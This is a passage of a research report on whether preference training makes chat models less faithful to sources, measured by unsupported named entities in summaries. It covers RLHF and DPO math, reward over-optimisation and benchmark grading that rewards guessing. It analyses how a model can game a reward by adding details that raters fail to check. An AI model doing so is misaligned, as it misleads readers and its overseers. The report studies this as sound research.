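# Does Training on Human Preferences Make Chat Models Less Faithful to Their Sources? Evidence from Named Entities in Summaries

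## The hypothesis and the background it needs

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn part of their behaviour from comparisons. A person, or increasingly another model, picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes the chat model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. One hypothesis is that these choices reward added detail whether or not anything supports it, so the models come to look more helpful while becoming less faithful to their sources. Summarisation is a convenient way to test this because the source text determines which details have support, and software can count the names, places and dates in a summary.

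In an invented example, two models summarise this news item: "The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road swimming pool. The mayor said the town could not afford the repairs."

> The council will close the Mill Road pool because the town cannot pay for repairs.

> The council under Mayor Helen Ward voted on 14 March to close the Mill Road pool because the town cannot pay for repairs.

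A rater with many more pairs to judge may prefer the longer version because it seems to be written by someone who knows the town. The item contains neither the mayor's name nor the date, but the rater would have to go back and look to notice, and nothing in the sentence prompts that. Ward may even be the mayor. The hypothesis starts from the guess that raters prefer the detailed version often enough to matter, though plenty of people like a short summary.

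### How a chat model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The result, a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. The model supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with unrelated text about governors, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, replies in two sentences that Bush was president and that he served from January 20, 2001 to January 20, 2009. The answer is concise, as Lambert says, but it includes two unrequested dates, both correct. Tülu 3 went through several kinds of training after pretraining, so we can't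 tell from this example which of them led it to add the dates.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which set the pattern for this step and the ones that follow. InstructGPT's SFT set had about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by hired contractors. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta stopped at 27,540 examples for its chat model. By then the model's answers were often as good as the handwritten ones, and the money seemed better spent on having people compare answers.

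For those comparisons, Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different variants of the model, and had to pick one. They then rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta gathered more than a million such choices. OpenAI had its contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, which is quicker because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs.

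People can't judge every answer a model produces during training, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, on their choices. The reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a single score, and it learns to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. During reinforcement learning, the chat model answers a fresh set of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the SFT model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

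Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. It also needs no new answers during training, as *Large Language Models* (2026) notes in an overview for engineers. The boundary between DPO and RLHF has since blurred. For the models in *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral uses an online variant of DPO in which the model being trained writes two new answers and a reward model ranks them. "Preference training" is a useful name for all of these methods because each one learns from a choice between answers.

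Since Tülu 3 in late 2024, many developers have added reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where the reward comes from a test such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs, and about ten thousand checkable prompts. The reinforcement learning stage has grown enormously since then, and some 2026 recipes train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. Checking arithmetic doesn't test whether a summary should contain a date, so this stage could leave the supposed habit unchanged or alter it in ways that are hard to predict. The reasoning models in *Ministral 3* combine several kinds of training. After training on maths and code, a language model grades their answers against written rubrics, which can cover faithfulness to the prompt, and a round of preference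 training follows.

### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

A summary is faithful (or grounded) if the source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true of the world. A summary that repeats a mistake in the source is faithful but not factual. The pool summary is not faithful, but it is factual if Ward is the mayor and the vote was on 14 March.

A hallucination is content that the source does not support. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, give the example of a summary that values a takeover at $4.2 billion when the figure in the source is $2.8 billion. An extrinsic hallucination is content that the source neither supports nor contradicts, like the date in the pool summary.

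These terms go back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020). They defined the terms slightly differently, which matters when comparing published rates. They sorted errors by where the material came from. One of their articles concerns Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London. A model's summary called him "Nigel Goldsmith", which they class as extrinsic because "Nigel" appears nowhere in the article, although it plainly conflicts with "Zac". Another summary called his rival Sadiq Khan a former mayor. They class that as intrinsic because it misuses the article's own words, although the article neither confirms nor contradicts it. Sorting by contradiction would make the first error intrinsic and the second extrinsic.

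Their best example is extrinsic on either definition. The article never gives the year of the election, but a model's summary and the journalist's own both supply "2016", which is correct but not supported by the article. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives a similar example, in which the article mentions only "Mr Juncker" and the summary has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

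Researchers have disagreed for years about whether adding such background is a fault. Cao and colleagues argue that it helps the reader, Maynez and colleagues accept it so long as it is true, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) says it could make summaries better. *HALoGEN* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, is stricter and counts any statement unfaithful to the source as hallucinated, even if it is correct. The metric of Katwe and colleagues gives credit for an addition when a human-written reference summary also contains it. The same summary can therefore score well or badly depending on the scheme. This report uses the strict view because its hypothesis is about grounding, and a reader who has only the summary and the source can't tell a title the model remembered from one it invented.

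How often the additions are true depends heavily on the model and on what is counted. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates and similar items in summaries by BART, a later model, and found that about 30% were extrinsic and roughly half of those were true. Current models contain far more factual information than these older ones, so the share of additions that are true is probably higher today.

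None of the models in these two studies had any preference training. They had learned to summarise by imitating the opening sentences of BBC articles, where journalists include details that the rest of the article leaves out. Imitation alone can therefore teach a model to add unsupported detail. Such detail in a chat model's summaries is evidence that preference training made the model less faithful only if the same model added less of it before that training.

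### What the labels "chat" and "instruct" reveal

You can't reliably tell from a model's name which training it had. You might guess that "instruct" means SFT and "chat" means RLHF. That guess is right for Llama 2-Chat, for which *Llama 2* describes SFT followed by five successive RLHF versions.

In almost all other model families, the labels "Chat" and "Instruct" do not reliably show which models had RLHF. InstructGPT is the standard example of a model trained with RLHF, while MPT-7B-Chat appears to have had none. Its model card, MosaicML's *MPT-7B-Chat* (2023), describes fine-tuning on five datasets and mentions no reward model or reinforcement learning. One of the datasets has "RLHF" in its name, but a developer can fine-tune on the text of a preference dataset without using the preferences. MosaicML also made the "Instruct" version by fine-tuning, and its announcement distinguishes the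 two models by their data.

At Mistral, the meaning of "Instruct" changed over time. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned their Instruct model on public instruction datasets and described no preference stage. They called the model a simple and preliminary demonstration, but they also called it a chat model and compared it with Llama 2 13B Chat. By 2026, Mistral was using "Instruct" for a Ministral 3 model trained with SFT and online DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an "Instruct" model trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Lambert dates the shift toward preference training to late 2023, after which developers needed it to release a good model.

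A study that compares "chat models" with "instruct models" and attributes the difference to RLHF may therefore have preference-trained models in both groups or in neither. Even with the models sorted correctly, a comparison of Llama 2-Chat with Mistral 7B Instruct would mix the effect of RLHF with the effects of different base models and training examples.

### The hypothesis in four links

Versions of this idea are common. *EvidenceRL* (2026) states that human feedback often rewards plausibility over verifiability, and *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) states that annotators make an overall judgement that might ignore factual errors. Each paper presents its claim as background to its own method and relies on earlier work to support it. The idea is easier to test when split into its parts.

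1. Raters prefer answers with added specifics, including specifics that the source does not support.
2. Reward models learn this preference.
3. A model that trains on the preference adds more specifics than it did before.
4. Some of what it adds has no support in the source.

The full causal explanation requires all four links to be true. A model could lose grounding for some other reason, as the BBC example shows, and link 4 would then appear to hold even though link 1 was false.

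**Raters.** OpenAI's instructions make it plausible that raters prefer summaries with unsupported details. Contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling InstructGPT's training data. OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluation, and its instructions for that stage require a summary to use only information from the input. This evidence is only suggestive, because the final instructions also treat unwarranted extra context as *unhelpful*, and the earlier raters may have felt the same way. The hypothesis would lose this link if raters compared pairs of summaries identical except for an unsupported detail and chose the one without it at least half the time. If they mostly rejected the unsupported detail, preference training ought to improve grounding. Length could also explain the preference, since *Olmo 3* reports a length bias in unfiltered preference data and added names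 make a summary longer. If the preference disappears when the summaries are equally long, raters were rewarding length rather than the details themselves.

**Reward models.** Here the test is to insert an unsupported name into a summary and see whether the score goes up. If on average it doesn't, the link breaks, and this could happen even with raters who love detail, because reward models are blunt instruments. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they had marked "significantly better" and on 54.7% of the pairs with a negligible difference, not much above a coin toss. One stray date may well be a small difference of that sort. Meta did worry about a related failure. It started its reward models from chat-model checkpoints so that the two would know the same things, since a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations. In summarisation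 the source is right there in the prompt, so ignorance is less of an excuse, but the reward model still has to make use of it. (DPO has no separate reward model, and there the equivalent check is whether training raises the probability of the detailed summary relative to the plain one.)

**The trained model.** A clean test compares a model just before preference training with the same model after it, on the same articles and at similar lengths. If the number of named items stays flat or falls, this link in the hypothesis fails. The comparison could still understate the effect. According to Lambert, much of Tülu 3's SFT data came from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which had already been through preference training. An SFT model that imitates them may pick up their habits before its own preference training begins.

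**Grounding.** A model can include more names in its summaries without adding unsupported ones, if the extra names all come from the source. Suppose a model's summaries contain five named items on average before preference training, one of them unsupported. If they contain ten afterwards, still with one unsupported, the extra names have added no unsupported ones, and the unsupported share has fallen from 20% to 10%. If two of the ten are unsupported, the share is unchanged but the number of unsupported details has doubled. That supports the hypothesis only weakly, since any change that made summaries fuller would have the same effect. If four of the ten are unsupported, both the number and the share have risen, and the increase is hard to explain by fuller summaries alone.

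## What theory predicts about added detail

If raters like detail and don't check it, preference training should push a model towards unsupported names. This mostly holds mathematically, but the same training can increase the number of unsupported names in summaries while reducing their share of all names. Whether the share rises or falls depends on how often raters check and how many of the source's names the summary hasn't already used.

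### The preference model and its optimum

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links scores to pairwise choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to request $x$, a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 0.1 gives 52.5%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

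Reinforcement learning then looks for the chat model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model. The second term penalizes moving away from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ over the answers the new model generates. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the new model often generates answers that the starting model almost never would.

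This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. The trick is to rewrite the whole objective as a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities sum to one. A divergence can't be negative, so the best possible $\pi$ is $\pi^*$ itself.

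In words, ideal training multiplies the probability that the SFT model gave each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to that constant. Because $\beta$ is usually small, training can greatly amplify a slight preference for added detail. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2.7, although raters would prefer that answer in only 52.5% of comparisons. A rating study would need thousands of pairs to detect that preference. Training also only rescales the probabilities of answers the SFT model could already give. If the SFT model never adds a mayor's name, the ideal model won't add one either, whatever the reward.

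In theory, DPO has the same optimum. Rearranging the solution gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Since Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, the $Z$ term cancels, and the developer can fit the chat model directly to the raters' choices. In practice the methods can give different results, because standard DPO optimises only the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. According to Lambert, training tends to lower the probability of both, especially the rejected one. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to text outside the training data. For a summariser, this could mean names that no rater judged or blander wording, and the formula doesn't determine which.

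### A toy model of a summary

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Before preference training, a summary has on average 4 entities that the source supports and 0.5 that it doesn't, and both counts follow Poisson distributions (the standard distribution for counts of independent events). Every entity earns a reward of $w = 0.1$. A rater notices an unsupported entity with probability $q$ and then deducts $c = 0.5$. The reward model copies the raters' average judgement perfectly, so a summary with $S$ supported and $U$ unsupported entities earns

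$$r = wS + (w - qc)\,U$$

Let $\beta = 0.1$ again. Multiplying a Poisson distribution by a factor that grows exponentially with the count gives another Poisson distribution with a different mean, so the optimum takes one line each:

$$\text{supported: } 4e^{w/\beta} = 4e \approx 10.9 \qquad \text{unsupported: } 0.5\,e^{(w-qc)/\beta} = 0.5\,e^{1-5q}$$

If raters catch one unsupported entity in ten, the average number of unsupported entities rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. If they catch three in ten, it falls to about 0.30. The average stays at 0.5 when they catch a share $q = w/c$, which here is one in five. Larger deductions lower that share, so raters who deduct 1 instead of 0.5 need to catch only one in ten.

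At $q = 0.1$, the summaries contain 65% more unsupported entities than before. But the number of supported entities grew even faster, so the unsupported share fell from 11% to 7%.

In this version of the model, the unsupported share can never rise, because supported and unsupported entities earn the same $w$ and only unsupported ones ever lose points. If raters never check, the share stays at 11%. Neither a preference for length, like the one *Olmo 3* reports, nor a preference for brevity changes this. If raters come to dislike names in general, both counts fall in proportion and the share stays the same.

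This model assumes that the source has an unlimited supply of names, but real sources have a limited number. The news item about the Mill Road pool has about two named items, a street and a weekday. Suppose instead that the source contains only 6 entities and that the starting model uses each with probability 2/3, which again makes 4 on average. Training multiplies the odds of using each one by $e$, from 2 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1. The probability rises to 84%, and the average rises to only about 5.1. The number of unsupported entities has no similar limit, because there are always more names to invent.

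| Chance that a rater notices, $q$ | Unsupported entities per summary | Unsupported share, unlimited source | Unsupported share, source with 6 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 11% | 11% |
| 0 | 1.36 | 11% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 4% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 3% | 6% |

Now the share rises, to about 14% at $q = 0.1$ and 21% when nobody checks. The number and the share both rise only if raters are inattentive and the source has few details left to add.

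A higher entity count alone is therefore very weak evidence about grounding. With the unlimited source, the total is 11.7 entities per summary at $q = 0.1$ and 11.2 at $q = 0.3$. These totals are similar, but one model has nearly three times as many unsupported entities as the other.

The weakest assumption is probably that raters value an unnoticed invention exactly as much as a supported name. Background that the article leaves out, such as Juncker's job title in the example from Cao and colleagues, might impress raters more than a name they have just read, so the share could rise even with a rich source. It would fall if raters instead found outside detail distracting. The toy model also assumes that training reaches its optimum, which real runs don't, so its numbers are useful for little beyond the direction of the change.

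### Pushing harder on the same reward

Over-optimisation means that the reward keeps rising during training while the quality the developer cares about peaks and then declines. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones of the same kind. An over-optimised model gets better at what the reward measures, even on new requests, but the reward is only a proxy for the developer's goal. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty as the main way to limit over-optimisation.

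Lowering $\beta$ in the toy model strengthens the effect of preference training. With the six-entity source and $q = 0.1$, the unsupported share is 12% at $\beta = 0.2$, 14% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 19% at $\beta = 0.05$. It rises because the summary already includes nearly all the supported entities, so more of the available reward comes from adding invented ones. But if raters catch three in ten unsupported entities, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the number per summary from 0.30 to 0.18. More preference training magnifies whatever the reward already favours, so it doesn't necessarily make summaries less grounded.

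A standard test for over-optimisation would probably miss this problem. Lambert reproduces an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a chat model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. The test is good at catching quirks of a single reward model. But if raters in both halves overlook the same invented date, both reward models will score it highly and the test will show no problem. In the toy model, the reward model makes no mistakes about the raters, so the remedy has to change the judgement itself, for example with a conservative reward model that deducts points for anything it can't trace to the source.

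### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Other explanations of unsupported detail don't depend on raters' preferences. One is that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to add such detail whenever the example answers contain facts the model doesn't have. The model can't produce those answers from what it knows, so it learns to answer confidently anyway.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions made from Wikidata entries, such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which facts the model already had, they prompted it in ten different ways and collected 170 answers to each question. They labelled a fact unknown if none of the 170 was right, which applied to 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different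 proportions of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm because the model had hardly learned them yet. With further training, the harm grew linearly as the model learned more of them. In a regression across all the runs, test accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for every tenth that consisted of known facts it had learned.

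The most extreme run used only unknown facts for training. After 50 passes, overall test accuracy had dropped to 25.8%, from 37.5% at the early stopping point. On questions that the base model had answered reliably, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. It also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data. So a model that learns unfamiliar locations can get worse at naming founders, which looks more like a general tendency to answer without grounds than confusion between particular facts.

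Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" removed most of the problem. With half the training set unknown, accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes. The model trained on the relabelled data answered somewhat more than half of the questions, and its accuracy on those was 61.8% at both points.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to summaries, because the experiment covers one model and very short answers, and Gekhman and colleagues leave longer text for later work. The models trained on BBC opening sentences look like a close analogue, but every answer in the question-answering experiment names one thing, so the damage shows up as a wrong name in place of a right one. A summariser with the same problem might name just as many entities as before and get more of them wrong. The one hint of something closer to over-generation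 is a finding, cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that newly learned answer entities become more probable even in unrelated contexts. This could put stray names into a summary.

Preference training might do the same kind of damage. Gekhman and colleagues note that DPO can also introduce new facts, though they didn't test this. The risk should be greatest when a stronger model wrote the preferred answers. When the model trains on its own answers, as in the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, those answers mostly contain facts it can already produce.

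However, missing knowledge can't explain every error. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions, the eight model set-ups had error rates of 2.5% to 37.2% when asked only for a name. Many of the errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts. Hu and colleagues think that a familiar association overrides the text of the prompt, as when a mention of special relativity leads a model to answer "Einstein" even though the passage excludes him. In a summary, the same effect would add a detail usually associated with a name in the article, such as a famous politician's best-known office, with or without preference training.

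### Grading that rewards guessing

The best-known rival explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that a base model will get some facts wrong even if its training data contain no errors, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that these errors persist through later training because of the tests developers use to judge their models.

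The argument is very short. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right has an expected score above zero, so guessing always beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit at all for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives a little. They propose to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and to say so in the question. Someone who is right with probability $p$ then gains from answering only if

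$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } p > t$$

The toy summariser faces nearly the same decision as someone guessing on an exam, since an extra entity is worth adding only if $w > qc$. An exam's answer key exposes every wrong answer, but the usual scoring doesn't penalise them. With a rater, the penalty for an invented entity may be severe, but the rater may not notice the invention.

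It's less clear that ordinary exam grading would encourage extra detail in a summary. A question about a birthday can only be answered well with a date, but a summary can be complete without the mayor's name. The effect depends on how the grader treats errors and extra details. If the grader fails any summary that contains an error, the model has a reason to leave details out, since five extra details that are each 80% likely to be correct are all correct only a third of the time. If the grader instead checks for a list of expected facts and ignores the rest, the model has a reason to include guesses. Kalai and colleagues criticize binary grading for giving no credit for omitting dubious details, but their formal treatment of longer text simply counts any response containing a falsehood as an error. They also study factuality rather than grounding.

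Their theory doesn't identify preference training as the cause either. The paper cites evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some hallucinations, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

The following year, the same team published a test of four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). They added a simple fix, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the fix lowered every model's score, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 49% to 42%. When each wrong answer lost a point, the fix raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated the scoring rule, the fix helped all four models at every penalty the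 team tried.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a useful fix, but it involved no model training, so it isn't evidence that the scores caused the models to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the 2025 paper, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

The most direct test of how the incentive affects training is in *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained two small chat models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Both models stopped abstaining entirely, as the argument predicts, but wrong answers became more common in one and less common in the other. Qwen2.5-7B had abstained on 32.5% of the questions before training. Its correct answers rose by 14 points and its wrong ones by 18.5, to 63.0%. Llama-3.1-8B had abstained on only 6%,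 and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because it got better at recalling the right ones.

Rewards can also push a model toward abstaining. When Gao and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, the Llama model's wrong answers dropped to 11.5%, but it declined to answer more than half the questions and its correct answers fell to 34.9%, below where it had started. They explain that the algorithm compares several answers to the same question, and that early in training, many groups with an abstention otherwise contain only wrong answers. Abstaining therefore earns the highest reward in those groups before the model has found any right answers. A gentler scheme in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which gives the same reward for stated uncertainty as for a correct answer, led Qwen3-8B to abstain on 55.2% of the questions in one test set,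 with a relative drop in accuracy of less than 15%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the size of the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors.

Released models can still abstain, though. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o abstains about half the time when its confidence is 77%, if the instructions allow it. A model that behaved purely like an exam-taker would never abstain. Teaching a model to follow a *stated* confidence threshold has been harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier training method failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds, and offers a new method meant to fix this.

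### Where the predictions part

The explanations differ on when unsupported names should appear during training. If unfamiliar facts cause them, they should already be common after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), especially after many passes over the data, and filtering out the unfamiliar facts should prevent them. If raters cause them, they should increase between the SFT model and the preference-trained model. This increase should be larger for texts that are tedious to check, and the share of names that are unsupported should rise most for articles with few names. If a pull towards familiar associations causes them, they should appear mainly with famous subjects, and at every stage of training.

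The guessing account predicts that models will invent more names when leaving one out looks like a failure. A form with a blank for the mayor's name should therefore produce more invented names than a free summary of the same article, and allowing the model to leave the blank empty should prevent many of them. If a model adds names nobody asked for to a free summary, a preference for detail explains this better than guessing does.

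These causes can also compound, because preference training multiplies the starting model's rate of unsupported entities. In the toy model at $q = 0.1$, a fine-tuning set that doubles the initial rate from 0.5 to 1 also doubles the final rate, from 0.82 to 1.65. Someone who measured only the finished model might blame the raters for all 1.65 unsupported entities per summary, although the raters' preferences only multiplied the initial rate by 1.65.

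## Counting named entities in summaries

To test these predictions, a researcher needs to know how many named items in real summaries are unsupported by the source, and what share of all the named items they make up. Software can calculate both for thousands of summaries with little effort, but it gets a fair number of individual names wrong. These mistakes matter most when the software makes more of them on one model's summaries than on another's.

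### From a summary to a number

Counting entities starts with a recogniser, a program that marks each stretch of text naming something and assigns it a type, such as person, organisation, place or date. Many researchers use spaCy, an open-source library that offers recognisers of several sizes. Katwe and colleagues use a transformer-based one, while *VoxSumm* (2026), a study of spoken news, uses a small, fast one. Some researchers count only people and others include dates and sums of money, so entity counts from two studies are rarely comparable.

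The next step is to look for each of the summary's entities in the source. If $G$ is the set of entities in the generated summary and $I$ the set in the source, then

$$\text{source precision} = \frac{|G \cap I|}{|G|} \qquad\qquad \text{density} = 100 \times \frac{|G|}{\text{words in the summary}}$$

The share of unsupported entities is one minus the source precision, if the entities are matched correctly. Some studies also report recall, $|G \cap I|/|I|$, the share of the source's entities that appear in the summary.

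Take another invented news item: "The National Rail Authority will close Denby station for repairs on Monday. Its director, Priya Nair, said the work would last six weeks. Trains to Corley will stop at Ashby instead." A model summarises it in 24 words:

> The NRA will close Denby station, which opened in 1987, for repairs on Monday. Director Priya Nair said the work would last six weeks.

| Entity in the summary | Same string in the source? | Supported by the source? |
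|---|---|---|
| NRA | No | Yes |
| Denby | Yes | Yes |
| 1987 | No | No |
| Monday | Yes | Yes |
| Priya Nair | Yes | Yes |
| six weeks | Yes | Yes |

Plain string matching finds four of the summary's six entities in the source, which gives a source precision of 67% and an unsupported share of 33%. A person would accept "NRA" as another name for the National Rail Authority, so the correct figures are 83% and 17%, and missing this one alias doubles the unsupported share. The density is 25 entities per 100 words either way.

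Katwe and colleagues ignore capitalization and expand acronyms, so that "WHO" matches "World Health Organization". Expanding acronyms would also let "NRA" match its full name in the source, unless the software used a fixed list and wrongly expanded it to "National Rifle Association".

Looser matching creates the opposite error of accepting wrong entities. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an article about the "Bolton-born boxer Amir Khan", whose birthplace a model changed to Boston in its summary. A rule that allows one-letter misspellings would accept Boston. For quantities, Katwe and colleagues allow a difference of 5%, so that "approximately 2.5 million" matches 2,487,000. That is sensible for crowds and budgets but not for years, because 1987 is within 2% of 2016.

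Neither strict nor loose matching detects when a summary gives a name from the source the wrong role. If the summary said that trains to Ashby would stop at Corley, both names would match even though the sentence would be wrong. Entity precision therefore misses many intrinsic hallucinations. This matters less for the hypothesis here, which concerns added names.

### How often an absent name is an error

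Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, asked annotators about entities that appeared in a summary but not in its source document. The annotators could infer 29% of them, and the other 71% counted as hallucinations.

Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, found a similar rate when they checked their software by hand. Thirteen of the 40 names it had flagged as hallucinated were false alarms. Five of these came from an article about a family called the Beebes, whom the software had failed to recognize as people in the source. As a further safeguard, Steen and Markert counted a name as hallucinated only if at least one of its words was missing from the source.

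As a rough guide, a raw unsupported share of 10% means a true share of about 7%. The correction will vary with the software and with how freely a model rewords its source, so borrowing one from another study is risky.

A name that the source doesn't support can still be true, so Cao and colleagues judge support and truth separately. They call an entity hallucinated if a reader can't directly infer it "in its generated context" from the source, so a name from the source in the wrong role also counts. About half of the extrinsic hallucinated entities in their BART summaries were correct. If we combine the two studies, 100 names missing from a source might include 29 that a reader could infer, about 35 true additions and about 35 false ones. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the studies used different models and instructions.

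Some readers want summaries to include true information that the source lacks. According to *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away* (Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues, 2025), legal experts draw heavily on outside knowledge when they write summaries, to put a document's main entities in context. A study of grounding should therefore report true additions separately from false ones, since adding a correct job title is a different fault from making up a mayor.

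### An index that also needs a reference summary

Katwe and colleagues combine several entity counts into an Entity Hallucination Index. It compares the summary with the source and also with $R$, the set of entities in a human-written reference summary. It has five factors:

- Extractiveness (EF) measures the overlap of source, reference and summary.
- Positive hallucination (PH) measures the overlap of reference and summary.
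- Over-focus (OF) measures the overlap of source and summary.
- Negative hallucination (NH) is the share of the summary's entities that appear in neither the source nor the reference.
- Lost focus (LF) is meant to capture entities in the reference that the summary leaves out.

$$\text{EHI} = \frac{e^{PH} + e^{EF}}{e^{PH} + e^{EF} + e^{NH} + e^{OF} + e^{LF}}$$

A higher index is supposed to mean a more faithful summary, but when the summary and the reference name the same entities, the index is almost the same whether the source contains all of those entities or none of them. It is 0.503 if all three texts name exactly the same entities, and 0.505 if the source contains none of the entities in the other two.

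This happens because over-focus appears only in the denominator and so lowers the score. Katwe and colleagues describe over-focus as covering entities that the reference left out, but their formula counts every entity that the summary shares with the source.

The index may still be useful for ranking summarisers. Across 16 systems in the SummEval benchmark, its rank correlation with human judgements was 0.58, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference. *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index* (2025) uses the index as a training reward. Plain source precision is a simpler and better measure of whether preference training makes a model less faithful to its source.

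### What the comparisons between models found

Under one version of the hypothesis, models labeled as chat models name many more entities than instruction-tuned models of similar size. The nearest published numbers come from studies with other aims, and none compares the two groups cleanly. Most date from 2023 and 2024 and describe models that developers have long since replaced.

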